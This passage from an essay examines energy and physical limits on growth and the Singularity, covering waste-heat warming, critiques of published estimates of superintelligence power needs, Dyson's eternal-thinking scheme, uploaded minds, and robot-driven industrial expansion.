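The Earth loses heat by radiating it into space. If people add heat, the surface warms until the planet radiates as much as it receives. In Balbi and Lingam's simple model, extra heat equal to a fraction *q* of the sunlight the Earth absorbs raises the average temperature by

288 × [(1 + *q*)^¼ − 1]

degrees, where 288 kelvin (15 °C) is roughly the present average.

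The world now uses about 20 terawatts. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), demand has grown six-fold in 75 years, or about 2.4% a year. Suppose it keeps growing at 2.3%, which is roughly tenfold per century. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, so 1% of that is 1,200 terawatts, or 60 times present use. Getting there takes

ln 60 / ln 1.023 ≈ 180 years

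| Extra heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Power | Warming in the simple model | Years from now at 2.3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,200 terawatts | 0.7 °C | 180 |
| 9% | 10,000 terawatts | 6 °C | 275 |
| 18% | 21,000 terawatts | 12 °C | 305 |
| 72% | 87,000 terawatts | 42 °C | 370 |

Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that a rapid warming of 6 °C might be enough to cause a worldwide collapse in biodiversity. Warming of 12 °C would make large regions too hot for people and most other mammals. With about 42 °C of warming, the Earth could start losing its oceans to space.

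The model probably underestimates warming because it leaves out feedbacks, such as warmer air holding more water vapour, which traps more heat. With standard estimates of the feedbacks, 1% would cause about 2 °C of warming. On the other hand, the dates assume that all the power adds heat, and growth has recently been slower. At the 1.7% growth that the Energy Institute reports for 2025, reaching 1% would take about 240 years.

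Nuclear fusion wouldn't help, because on Earth a growing fusion industry would reach the heat limit long before it ran short of fuel. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, estimate that the deuterium in the oceans could supply 15.8 trillion exajoules. At present rates of energy use, that would last 26 billion years, much longer than the Sun.

Whether 1,200 terawatts is enough for uploaded minds depends on how much power each one needs. It could run 1.9 trillion minds at 625 watts each, but only 1.9 billion at 625 kilowatts. Eight billion minds at 625 kilowatts would use 5,000 terawatts and warm the Earth by about 3 °C, even without feedbacks. More efficient chips would allow more minds for the same heat. Running the minds in orbit would avoid this warming because their heat would go straight into space, whereas power beamed down to Earth would become heat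 here.

Waste heat also limits how many minds can live on Earth at once, but not how long they can live there. The warming it causes would level off if energy use stopped growing, and would fade if energy use fell. Carbon dioxide, by contrast, builds up in the air.

### Does the Earth have only 6.5 years of room left?

Zhu and Zhu (2026) are much more worried about heat from computing. In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, they argue that the planet's "existing heat outlet is already performing near maximum capacity". They fear that growing numbers of AI systems could push the Earth past a tipping point, but they don't give a figure for the limit.

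The heat the Earth can shed has no such maximum, though, because a warmer surface radiates more. In Balbi and Lingam's model, each degree of warming lets the Earth shed about 1,700 terawatts more, or perhaps 600 with feedbacks. Even the lower figure is 30 times all the energy people use. The warming may still do a lot of damage.

A sequel, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026), calculates how much more heat the Earth can absorb before global warming reaches 1.5 °C. It multiplies the remaining margin of 0.3 °C by an estimate of the heat needed to warm the Earth by one degree, which gives 1.42 × 10²³ joules. The Earth is gaining about 2.19 × 10²² joules a year, so the margin would last 6.5 years. After that, Zhu and Zhu expect the global ecosystem to collapse. They think the collapse could come in four to five years if AI grew without restraint.

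But nearly all of that yearly gain is sunlight that the Earth does not radiate away, mainly because of greenhouse gases. Oxford's Environmental Change Institute estimates that heat released directly by people, including through their machines, accounts for about 3% of the current rate of warming. Without it, the 6.5 years would become about 6.7. AI used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to Nachtrieb and Smith, which comes to less than 0.01% of the Earth's yearly heat gain.

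To cut the 6.5 years to five through waste heat alone, AI would have to release an average of about 200 terawatts over those five years, ten times humanity's total power use. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that direct heat is a minor factor today and that carbon emissions are the main cause, but they still count the whole imbalance as human waste heat in their equation.

Zhu and Zhu's date for reaching 1.5 °C is reasonable, though not for the reasons they give. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) puts human-caused warming at 1.37 °C in 2025 and its rate at 0.27 °C per decade, which would bring it to 1.5 °C in about five years. Zhu and Zhu's method implies a rate of 0.46 °C per decade, which is too fast, but it also starts too far below 1.5 °C. However, governments chose 1.5 °C as a target because risks grow with warming, and there is no good evidence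 that the whole global ecosystem collapses at that point.

Zhu and Zhu also suggest, more convincingly, that an orbital data centre should keep more heat off the Earth than its launch adds. Satellites launched by Starship would easily meet this condition, since they would offset the launch energy in about five months.

### Why steady growth has to stop

In *Energy requirements of the singularity*, Anders Sandberg projected the growth of electricity use much further into the future. In about 300 years, demand would equal all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and in 911 years it would equal the Sun's entire output. After about 1,613 years, people would have used up all the energy in the Solar System, even if they could turn matter completely into energy.

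These dates assume that electricity use keeps doubling every 19.3 years, which would take it from 2.5 terawatts to the sunlight that reaches the Earth in about 16 doublings. Total energy use has grown more slowly, doubling every 44.8 years in the long-run trend that Sandberg fits. Starting from 20 terawatts, it would reach the level of the Earth's sunlight in about 590 years and the Sun's output in about 2,000. Sandberg calls this extrapolating "wildly" and argues that the trends will have to break long before then.

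Nachtrieb and Smith get much earlier dates by supposing that energy use grows by 15% a year, as AI's electricity use has recently. They calculate that waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. But they apply AI's growth rate to all the energy the world uses. AI used only about one part in 380 of that in 2024, so it would need about 40 extra years of 15% growth just to catch up with today's total. They also accept that high electricity prices could slow the growth. (Smith works for Blue Origin, one of the companies planning data centres in orbit.)

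Even a huge new energy supply would extend exponential growth by relatively little time. The Sun gives off about 2.2 billion times as much energy as the Earth intercepts. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, moving from the Earth's share to the Sun's whole output would allow only about 950 more years of growth.

### The speed of light

After the Sun, people could move on to other stars, but no faster than light. After *t* years, they could have reached at most a sphere with a radius of *t* light-years, whose volume is proportional to *t*³. If stars are spread fairly evenly, the available energy and material can therefore grow no faster than *t*³. This polynomial growth never has to stop in this simple picture, but its percentage rate keeps falling, because *t*³ grows by a fraction of about 3/*t* each year. That is 3% a year after a century, 0.3% after a thousand years and 0.0003% after a million.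 Any fixed rate of exponential growth will therefore overtake it.

By Nachtrieb and Smith's formula, a civilisation whose energy use grew by 2.3% a year would hit this limit in about 1,800 years. It would then occupy a sphere with a radius of about 130 light-years, with most of the galaxy still untouched, and its frontier would have to move faster than light to sustain that growth.

Storage has a limit as well. The Bekenstein bound is the most information that a region of space can hold. For a sphere with a mass of *M* kilograms and a radius of *R* metres, it is

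2.577 × 10⁴³ × *M* × *R* bits

A one-kilogram memory with a radius of ten centimetres could therefore hold at most 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. The petabyte needed for a person's synapses is only 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, so the bound doesn't constrain individual uploaded minds and matters only for endless growth. An expanding civilisation's mass can grow as *t*³ and its radius as *t*, so Sandberg concludes that its total information can grow no faster than *t*⁴. This is faster than its energy can grow, but still polynomial.

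### Computers around the Sun

The usual proposal for using all the Sun's power is a Dyson swarm, a huge number of separate solar collectors orbiting it. (A solid shell would be unstable and probably impossible to build.) A Matrioshka brain is a swarm that computes, arranged in layers like Russian nesting dolls. The inner layer runs hot on sunlight, the next runs on the first layer's waste heat, and so on outwards. At 625 kilowatts each, the Sun's output could support about 600 billion billion minds. The swarm would still have to get rid of its heat, and for its outermost layer to do so at 300 kelvin, that layer would need to be about 1.7 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. At 50 kelvin, erasing a bit could take a sixth as much energy as at 300 kelvin, but the layer would have to be twice as far out as Neptune. A signal from the centre would take over eight hours to reach it, so a single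 mind would have to stay in one small part of the swarm or think very slowly.

### Thinking for ever on a finite supply of energy

The Sun will last about another five billion years, and the smallest stars will last trillions. In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson, who also proposed the swarm, worked out how a mind might keep thinking after all the stars had burned out.

The scheme depends on the universe getting colder. The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so at half the temperature a mind could have the same thought for half the energy. Suppose it has a store of energy *E*. It spends half on a first period of thinking, then hibernates until its surroundings are half as warm. It spends half of what is left, hibernates again, and so on. Its total energy use is

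*E*/2 + *E*/4 + *E*/8 + … = *E*

Each period has half as much energy as the one before, but each thought also takes half as much, so every period contains the same number of thoughts. There are infinitely many periods, so the mind has infinitely many thoughts and never uses more than *E*.

In Dyson's own, more gradual version, the mind's thinking slows in proportion to its temperature as it cools. Each thought also takes less energy, so the mind's power use falls with the square of the temperature. But the maximum rate at which it can radiate heat falls faster, with the cube, so a mind that stayed awake would eventually overheat. It therefore has to sleep for a growing share of the time while its radiator keeps working.

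In Dyson's example, the mind's total experience grows with the fourth root of time, so doubling it takes 16 times as long. It still grows without limit. A society as complex as present humanity would need about 6 × 10³⁰ joules to last for ever, which the Sun gives off in a little over four hours. (Dyson wrote eight.)

### Why it probably wouldn't work

Krauss and Starkman raise several objections in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*. Krauss, a physicist, thought a computer would need 10 terawatts to match a brain.

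The most serious limit comes from the accelerating expansion of the universe, which astronomers discovered in 1998, long after Dyson's paper. If a constant energy in empty space causes the acceleration, the universe won't keep cooling towards absolute zero, because faint radiation from the edge of the observable universe would keep everything at or above about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. The energy needed for each thought would then stop falling, so a finite store of energy would allow only a finite number of thoughts.

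If the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, a civilisation couldn't keep collecting more energy forever, because everything outside our local group of galaxy clusters would eventually move out of reach. Krauss and Starkman estimate that within a little over two trillion years, even the light from those places will be too stretched to detect. They argue that the energy anyone could collect is finite in other kinds of expanding universe too, because gravity can pull in only so much matter and radiation keeps thinning out.

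Hibernation also needs an alarm clock, which uses some energy and will eventually break. If it breaks while everyone is asleep, nobody will wake up to fix it. Spare clocks would help, just as spare copies of a mind do. A backup scheme that slowly adds copies would need only about 53 to protect a mind for 10⁵⁰ years. Protecting the mind for ever would take an unlimited number of copies, which is impossible with a finite supply of matter.

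Reversible computing doesn't make the scheme work, because a mind with finite memory must still erase old memories or eventually repeat the same states. Krauss and Starkman don't think endless repetition would count as life. The mind could run for a very long time before it had to repeat itself, because the number of possible states for a petabyte of memory has about 2.4 million billion digits.

According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson argued that his scheme could still work if the mind were an analog computer instead of a digital one. An analog computer stores information in quantities that vary smoothly, such as the distances between grains of dust, so it might avoid the objection that a finite machine eventually runs out of separate energy levels. But the scheme still fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. Whether it will is an open question. *Life, the Universe,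 and almost Everything* (2009) points out that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, might change with time, though life also eventually dies out in most of the futures it considers.

### For ever and for a very long time

Even if Krauss and Starkman are right, they rule out only a life that never ends. They think there is enough energy for beings with metabolisms like ours to survive for more than 10⁵⁰ years, unless matter decays first. Their argument does not support the prediction that uploaded minds would die out when fossil fuels run out, within about the next few centuries. Industrial civilisation is only about 250 years old, and a mind that lasted until the Sun burned out would live 20 million times as long.

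## What energy and material limits mean for Singularity forecasts

Most Singularity forecasts are about this century, so limits that would take thousands of years to matter don't affect them. But a shortage of power or materials could delay a Singularity, keep it small, slow it down, or end whatever came after it.

### Kurzweil's dates and his solar forecast

Kurzweil expects AI to reach human level by 2029 and the Singularity to arrive in 2045. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. An energy shortage could make these forecasts wrong only if it came within the next twenty years or so.

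Kurzweil thought solar power would prevent an energy shortage. Econlib (2008) quotes his reasoning that solar power was doubling every two years, which multiplies it by about 1,000 in 20 years, so it would meet all the world's energy needs by 2028. Gizmodo later quoted him as saying that solar supplied half a percent of the world's energy and was eight doublings, or 16 years, from 100%. In March 2016 he put the share at 2%, with six doublings to go, according to Solar Power World (2016). Fortune (2016) pointed out that six doublings of 2% would make 128%, and called even 100% extremely unlikely because fossil fuel companies would resist. The supply of sunlight was not an obstacle, since solar would need only one part in 10,000 of it, by the estimate in Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil*.

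The predicted growth rate was about right at first. PV Tech's *Could Kurzweil be right about solar, the Google of energy?* gives the world's solar capacity as 16 gigawatts in 2008 and 104 gigawatts about four years later, a doubling roughly every 18 months. But the assumed starting point was too high. In 2015 solar panels produced about 1% of the world's electricity, and electricity was only about a fifth of energy use, so solar supplied about 0.2% of all energy, not 2%.

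Growth has since slowed to one doubling about every three years. In 2024 solar panels produced around 2,100 terawatt-hours, 7% of the world's electricity but only a little over 1% of its total energy use. To meet Kurzweil's date, output would have to grow more than eightyfold between 2024 and 2028. At one doubling every three years, it would reach that level in about 2043, or a few years sooner if electric cars and heat pumps cut total energy use.

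Econlib doubted that the two-year doubling would last. Other critics objected that Kurzweil treated solar power as an information technology. A chip can do more when its transistors shrink, but a solar panel has to stay large to catch the light. Falling prices also don't guarantee that the number of panels will grow at the same rate, since people still need land, money and a grid connection.

### Is electricity holding AI back?

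Kurzweil's date for the Singularity doesn't depend on his date for solar power, because AI needs only a small part of the world's energy. Data centres of all kinds used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports that the IEA expects them to use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 under governments' stated policies. That is growth of about 16% a year, but 1,000 terawatt-hours is only 0.6% of all the energy people use now. A society with half as much energy as we use now could run all these data centres if it chose to.

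Getting the electricity to the right place is harder. Morales's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026) reports the IEA's finding that power production and distribution are barely keeping up with AI, and that the grid is a tighter bottleneck than chips. The agency counts 93 large AI sites with a planned capacity of about 50 gigawatts, nearly as much as all data centres drew on average in 2025. EconoTimes' *AI Demand Could Lift Data Center Spending to $2.1 Trillion by 2028* (2026) reports that the IEA rules out faster growth in demand because of bottlenecks. But the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026) notes that consumption rose sharply even as the bottlenecks tightened. So power supply is probably slowing AI's growth somewhat but has not stopped it.

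If AI's electricity supply stopped growing tomorrow, a hundredfold gain in effective computation, which counts better algorithms as well as more computation, would take 3.2 years instead of 1.8. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) cites estimates that the computation used to train AI grows 4.6-fold a year and that better algorithms make each operation three times as effective each year. Together these multiply effective computation by about 14 a year. Without growth in electricity, more efficient chips would still add 40% more computation a year, so with better algorithms effective computation would grow 4.2-fold a year.

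This is probably too hopeful, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms. If algorithms stopped improving as well, the hundredfold gain would take nearly 14 years. That could make a forecast like Kurzweil's wrong by a decade or more, but the delay would last only until someone built more power plants.

### The case that superintelligence would need too much power

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, thought energy would do much more than delay AI. They estimated a superintelligence's power use by multiplying four numbers:

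12 watts × 2.7 × 10¹⁴ × 8 million × 3 ≈ 7.8 × 10²² watts

The estimate starts with the 12 watts a human brain uses and multiplies that by the assumed gap in efficiency between brains and computers. It then multiplies by 8 million, the number of people the machine would have to outperform if 1% of humanity spends a tenth of its time on planning and coordination. The last factor is 3, the margin by which the machine is assumed to need to outperform them, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. The resulting power requirement is over 400,000 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

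In a more generous version, the machine had to beat only one person and ran a thousand times more efficiently. It still needed 10 terawatts, about eight times the generating capacity of the United States. Stiefel and Coggan concluded that superintelligence on existing kinds of computer was "highly unlikely" in the foreseeable future.

Their efficiency figure comes from a very detailed simulation of 10 million neurons, which drew 270 kilowatts for eight hours to reproduce one second of brain activity. Eight hours is about 29,000 seconds, but they multiply by 300,000. Another step gives a result about four times too high, by their own numbers. With both errors corrected, the generous version needs around 230 gigawatts, a fifth of American generating capacity.

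The larger problem is that they assume a machine must do as much computation as a detailed model of a brain to be as intelligent, and they explicitly reject short cuts. That is a fair assumption about uploading, but AI doesn't have to copy a brain. Since 2023 it has learned to finish software jobs that take a skilled person a day or more, and it has solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. In 2025 all the world's data centres together used less than a hundredth of the 10 terawatts, and most of them were doing work other than AI. These systems don't outdo people at everything, so nobody knows yet how much power a superintelligence would use, but estimates based on brain simulations are a poor guide.

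### Which kinds of Singularity need a lot of energy

How much energy a Singularity would take depends on what the word means. In *Energy requirements of the singularity*, Sandberg goes through nine meanings:

| Meaning | Energy it would need |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | More, unless efficiency improves faster than activity grows |
| Self-improving technology, intelligence explosion, or the emergence of superintelligence (three meanings) | Unclear: little if it takes a few clever insights, a lot if it takes a massive search |
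| Prediction horizon, beyond which nobody can foresee events | No particular amount |
| Phase transition, such as people and computers joining into a "global brain" | Perhaps a large fixed amount, perhaps none |
| Complexity disaster, in which growth causes crises at shorter and shorter intervals | Rapidly rising, which is what causes the crises |
| Inflexion point, when progress is halfway to its end | No particular amount, though it might coincide with peak energy use |
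| Infinite progress | Impossible in a universe like ours |

So only a complexity disaster requires fast-growing resource use by definition. A period in which machines change the world faster than people can foresee could, as far as anyone knows, use fairly little energy and material. Sandberg calls this a "quiet singularity".

It could also be small and intense. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson has argued that as systems become more complex, they use more power per kilogram. Sandberg works out what this would mean for cooling. A ball of radius *R* and density *ρ* that uses *Φ* watts per kilogram produces heat in proportion to its volume, but radiates it only from its surface. At temperature *T* the largest possible radius is

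*R* = 3*σT*⁴ / (*ρΦ*)

where *σ* is the constant from the radiation formula for orbital radiators. At the density of water and 77 °C, a ball that uses 10 watts per kilogram can have a radius of about 26 centimetres. At 1,000 watts per kilogram, the limit is 2.6 millimetres. Pumping coolant through the ball would allow a larger one, but the radius would still shrink as the power per kilogram rose. Sandberg imagines small, dense "detonations" of this kind that use up local resources and then perhaps spread.

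Kurzweil's own version is much bigger. In his 2005 book, he predicts that the machine intelligence created in 2045 will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time. Even on the lowest estimate of what a brain computes, 10¹⁵ operations per second, that comes to 6.5 × 10³³ operations per second. If chips keep improving by 40% a year until 2045, running that intelligence would take about 40 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

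A computer at the Landauer limit that erased one bit per operation could do the same work on 19 terawatts, roughly what the world uses now. Sandberg expected efficiency to reach the limit around 2048. If efficiency improves by 40% a year from that of present chips, and each operation erases 100 bits, it would reach the limit in about 2069. Energy therefore doesn't rule out a Singularity in 2045, but it makes one of the size Kurzweil predicted very hard to believe without a new kind of computer.

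### How much room there is for explosive growth

An economy could change radically with much less than that. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) define explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30% a year. They think widespread automation followed by such growth is about as likely as not this century, and they ask whether limits on energy, land or capital would prevent it.

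Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and that built-up land could grow nearly a hundredfold. (They put sunlight at about a quarter of the usual figure and energy use at about double, so the real gap is more like 8,500-fold.) If output needed energy and land in the same proportions as now, it could still grow a hundredfold, which would take just under 18 years at 30% a year. They also try a rougher method. Since farming began, economic growth has sped up about thirtyfold and has met one new bottleneck, slower population growth. From this, a statistical rule of thumb gives a 40% chance of another bottleneck before growth speeds up another tenfold. They think the true chance is substantially lower and judge it "unlikely" that these limits would block explosive growth.

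Waste heat would become a problem well before sunlight ran short. Using 1,200 terawatts of energy, 60 times the present level, could warm the Earth by 0.7 to 2 °C, and energy use growing 30% a year would reach that level in 16 years. Solar panels would add less heat than other sources, which would allow a few more years of growth. If output grew 30% a year until 2100, it would increase about 270 million times. Physical limits are therefore too distant to keep explosive growth from starting, but on Earth they are close enough to end it within a few decades.

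A shortage of capital might slow growth sooner. The stock of factories and machines would have to grow by 30% a year, and Erdil and Besiroglu note that China's grew by about 10% a year for long periods and 15% at best. They think AI could help double that.

One of their arguments depends on how much computation human-level work takes, the same uncertain number that affects the cost of uploading. If it takes 10¹⁵ operations per second, an AI worker costs about $15,000 at 2023 prices, and explosive growth requires society to invest around 20% of its income, which is a normal rate. If it takes 10¹⁶, an AI worker costs $150,000, and society would have to invest all of its income. Cheaper chips would reduce the investment needed, and AI may need less computation than a brain for the same job.

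### The "crisis of noosphere"

In *The 'crisis of noosphere' as a limiting factor*, Lahoz-Beltra (2014) was much more pessimistic about whether energy supplies can keep up with growth. "Noosphere" is an old word for the sphere of human thought, which Lahoz-Beltra uses to mean the Internet. The essay describes three scenarios.

In the first scenario, the information on the Internet grows exponentially without limit. In 2013, the Internet uses the output of 30 nuclear plants, or 2% of the world's electricity. By 2045 it needs 990 plants, or 66%. By 2062 it needs 1,500 plants, or all of the world's electricity, and the Internet collapses. Lahoz-Beltra concludes that the Singularity is impossible with current technology.

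These numbers rise in a straight line, by 30 plants a year, rather than exponentially. If the Internet's power use had doubled every two years along with its data, it would have taken all the world's electricity by about 2024. The program also doubles the data every four months instead of every two years, because it uses a growth rate of 2 per year. Even the straight line was far too steep. It implies that the Internet would use 26% of the world's electricity by 2025, when data centres used about 1.5%. Networks and personal devices add to that, but not nearly enough to close the gap. The essay left out improvements in efficiency, which offset most of the growth.

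The second scenario treats the Internet as a predator and electricity as its prey, like foxes and rabbits. If *E* is the electricity supply and *N* is the size of the Internet, then

d*E*/d*t* = *E*(*a* − *cN*)
d*N*/d*t* = *N*(*cE* − *b*)

A large Internet uses up the electricity supply, then shrinks for lack of power, which lets the supply recover. This cycle repeats, and neither the Internet nor the supply disappears. The third scenario subtracts a small term, 0.01*E*², from the growth of electricity to represent depletion. With Lahoz-Beltra's settings, this makes the cycles fade until the Internet settles at 90% of its average size in the second scenario.

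Rabbits are a bad model for solar power because running a server today doesn't reduce tomorrow's sunlight. High demand also usually leads people to build more power plants. But the essay sensibly suggests a network that can shrink when power is scarce, which would make it much more likely to survive a shortage. Uploaded minds could do this by pausing or slowing down. Lahoz-Beltra also hoped that far more efficient computers, made partly of DNA, would let the Singularity happen after all.

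### A billion brains, or a trillion

Jacob Cannell thinks the brain is close to the best possible computer, which suggests another cap. If more intelligence always takes more energy, a fast intelligence explosion might stall at around a billion brain-equivalents until the machines built more power plants. At 625 watts each, a billion brain-equivalents would draw 625 gigawatts, which is 11 times what data centres used in 2025 and more than a sixth of the world's electricity.

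Some people found this argument reassuring, because a jump in intelligence would come with a jump in power use that electricity companies could see. Others replied that people would lose control of events long before the billionth brain-equivalent. They also objected to measuring intelligence in brain-equivalents, because groups that use the same energy can differ widely in ability. A rocket company's staff eat about as much as the same number of teenagers, but only the staff can build a rocket. Similarly, a billion brain-equivalents that shared everything they learned might be far more capable than a billion people using the same energy.

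In early 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts about "digital minds", meaning computer systems with subjective experience, whether uploaded or not. The experts had to assume that the first digital mind would be an AI system created by 2040. Their median forecast was that within five years of its creation, digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans, and within ten years, as much as a trillion humans.

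Participants suggested in their comments that energy would become a bottleneck only after people had made many digital minds. One participant wrote that AI would run into energy limits around 2030 on the current path, but that supply might grow substantially, perhaps with nuclear fusion by 2040. These are individual remarks, and the survey didn't poll anyone on these claims.

The ten-year forecast of a trillion minds is hard to reconcile with the energy they would need. One participant reasoned that a trillion minds running at 10¹⁵ operations per second each would need 10²⁷ operations per second, and that this much effective computation might well be available. On present chips, it would take 625 terawatts, about 30 times as much energy as the world uses. Even if every mind were as efficient as a brain, a trillion would need 20 terawatts, as much as the world uses now. At that efficiency,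 a billion would need only 20 gigawatts. The five-year forecast of a billion is therefore believable in terms of energy, but the forecast of a trillion requires much better algorithms, a few minds with enormous capacity, or an energy industry that grows faster than any has before.

### How fast an energy system can double

There is a simple upper limit on how fast an energy system can grow by its own efforts. Suppose it produces power *P*, reinvests a share *f* of its output in new equipment, and has an energy payback time of *τ*. Building one extra watt of capacity takes as much energy as that watt delivers in time *τ*, so capacity grows at the rate

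d*P*/d*t* = *fP*/*τ*

This is exponential growth, with a doubling time of

ln 2 × *τ*/*f*

With a payback time of one year, the system doubles in about 8 months if it reinvests all its electricity, which leaves none for anything else, and in 7 years if it reinvests a tenth.

Equipment also wears out. If it lasts *L* years, the system has to reinvest a share of about *τ*/*L* just to stay the same size, which is 1/30 for panels that last 30 years. That raises the doubling time from 7 years to about 10. In practice, the solar industry has grown faster than this because it can also use energy from coal and gas.

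### The industrial explosion

Some researchers expect an "industrial explosion" to follow the intelligence explosion, with robot factories building more robot factories. The industrial explosion would probably start later and go more slowly, since copying a program can take minutes, while building a factory involves physical work such as pouring concrete. These researchers describe three stages. AI first directs human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Then robots replace the workers, and finally much smaller machines replace the robots.

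One estimate of how fast robots could double is based on American manufacturing, which has about $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings and adds about $2.6 trillion of value a year. If all of that added value went into new factories, the stock of factories would double in around two years, and better management by AI might cut this to one year or less. Another estimate is based on how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back what it cost to build. A simple calculation gives five months, and various corrections bring it to about a year.

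| What doubles | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| The world's solar output, 2015 to 2024 | 3 years |
| An American-style economy with robot workers, running entirely on solar power | 17 months |
| Robots that build robots with today's technology | About 1 year |
| An American-style economy with robot workers, running mostly on fossil fuels | 7 months |
| A throwaway solar grid that robots build | 10 days to a month |

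The two American cases assume that the economy reinvests everything it makes. The solar case is slower because today's panels take longer than any other equipment to return the energy used to make them. Most of a panel's weight helps it survive 25 years outdoors. The throwaway grid avoids that weight by using a plastic film about as heavy per square metre as office paper, which robots would roll out on the ground and replace after a year. Including batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the grid would return the energy used to build it in about ten days. Factories and delays stretch the doubling time to a couple of weeks or more.

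This would make an energy descent almost irrelevant, but the estimate covers only the power supply. Chips, robots and vehicles have much longer supply chains and might double far more slowly. The film also depends on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. Making enough film for 100 terawatts, five times the world's present energy use, would take more caesium and iodine than known reserves contain. Manufacturers could get iodine from seawater and probably find a design without caesium.

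Warming also affects where growth should stop. One estimate of how many robots the Earth could support gives them 5% of its sunlight, enough for 100 trillion robots at 100 watts each, or 10,000 terawatts in total. If all of that were extra heat, it would warm the planet by about 6 °C in the simple model and perhaps 17 °C with feedbacks. The warming would be about half as much if the power came from solar panels on grassland. An economy whose energy use doubled every year would go from 20 terawatts to the much safer level of 1,200 in six years.

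People might also refuse to let robots cover the countryside. The most recent doubling in the number of robots took six years, and factories still need permits, investors and grid connections. The one-year estimates are best read as what machines could do if people did not block or delay them.

### Depletion against self-sufficiency

In a 2010 online discussion, a commenter noted that believers in peak oil and believers in the Singularity had much in common. Both groups included many engineers, projected trends into the future, and thought that business as usual couldn't last. But one group expected civilisation to decline for lack of energy, while the other expected machines to transform it. The commenter found this disagreement odd because a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann implies that rational people who start with the same assumptions, and know each other's conclusions, shouldn't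 go on disagreeing.

A reply pointed out that both sides could be right, since computers might keep improving while energy became more expensive. In that case, people who developed AI too slowly might run out of the energy to do it, but if they rushed, they might build something dangerous. So far, the side that expected better machines has been closer to right. Sixteen years later, the world uses more energy and AI has advanced enormously.

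For uploaded minds the race continues after the Singularity's start date. They need machines that can power and rebuild themselves before the fossil-fuelled industry that supports them gives out. Take the power first. Suppose fossil fuels, now about 16 of the world's 20 terawatts, decline by 2% a year, and only solar grows to replace them. If solar doubles every three years, total energy falls by about 6% over seven years and then starts to rise. If solar doubles every seven years, the total falls by 19% over 22 years. (Both figures count a unit of electricity as equal to a unit of fuel, which makes the fall look worse than it would feel.)

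A 6% fall is about as bad as a severe recession. A 19% fall that lasted two decades might seriously damage the industries that make solar panels. New panels also take energy to make before they produce any, so replacing a 2% shortfall takes another 2% of supply up front if the payback time is one year, and 8% if it is four years. A government facing shortages might delay building panels, which would make the next year's shortage worse. It is therefore very important to start building them early, and the world has at least begun to do so.

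Making every part is the harder requirement. A machine industry can't survive alone until it reaches full material closure, meaning it can make everything it needs, and computer chips are likely to come last. While trade continues, even at a much lower level, the industry can trade for what it can't make. Its survival therefore depends on whether machines learn to make everything before the human economy becomes too small or too divided to make chips.

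The order of events therefore matters more than the date of peak oil. If AI becomes good enough to design and run whole supply chains in the next couple of decades, fossil fuels would still be plentiful, and the chance of getting those supply chains working looks good. If AI stalls for fifty years while energy supplies decline steeply, there might be no uploaded minds to save. The dangerous case is in between, where people have uploaded themselves but still depend on chip plants that nobody can afford to keep open.

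### Could people try again?

If industrial civilisation collapsed before machines could maintain themselves, survivors would have to rebuild it with less fossil fuel than was available the first time. How much less would depend on the cause. A war or a pandemic in the next few decades would leave most of the world's coal in the ground. Reserves are about a trillion tonnes, and the whole world mined less than a billion tonnes in 1900, so survivors could burn coal at that rate for over a thousand years. Many of the easy seams near the old industrial towns are gone, but large open-pit mines would remain. Oil would be much harder to get, since most new wells need equipment that only an advanced industry can make. If fossil fuel depletion caused the collapse, there might be little coal or oil left to restart with.

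Rebuilders would have some advantages over the first industrialists. They would know what was possible, and some of the instructions would survive. Metal would be easier to find, because the steel and copper in a ruined city are far more concentrated than in any ore. Rivers could still power hydroelectric dams, which now produce about as much electricity each year as the whole world generated in the late 1960s, when factories were already making simple chips. Charcoal can replace coal in making iron, though it takes a lot of forest. A second industrial revolution without fossil fuels would probably be slower and smaller, but there is no obvious physical reason it couldn't produce computers.

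Minds stored in glass could survive a long wait for a second attempt at the Singularity after a collapse. The first attempt took about 250 years, from the early steam engines to today's AI. If the second took ten times as long, glass plates that last 10,000 years would still be readable, but somebody would have to want to read them. If AI caused the collapse, there might be nobody left to make another attempt.
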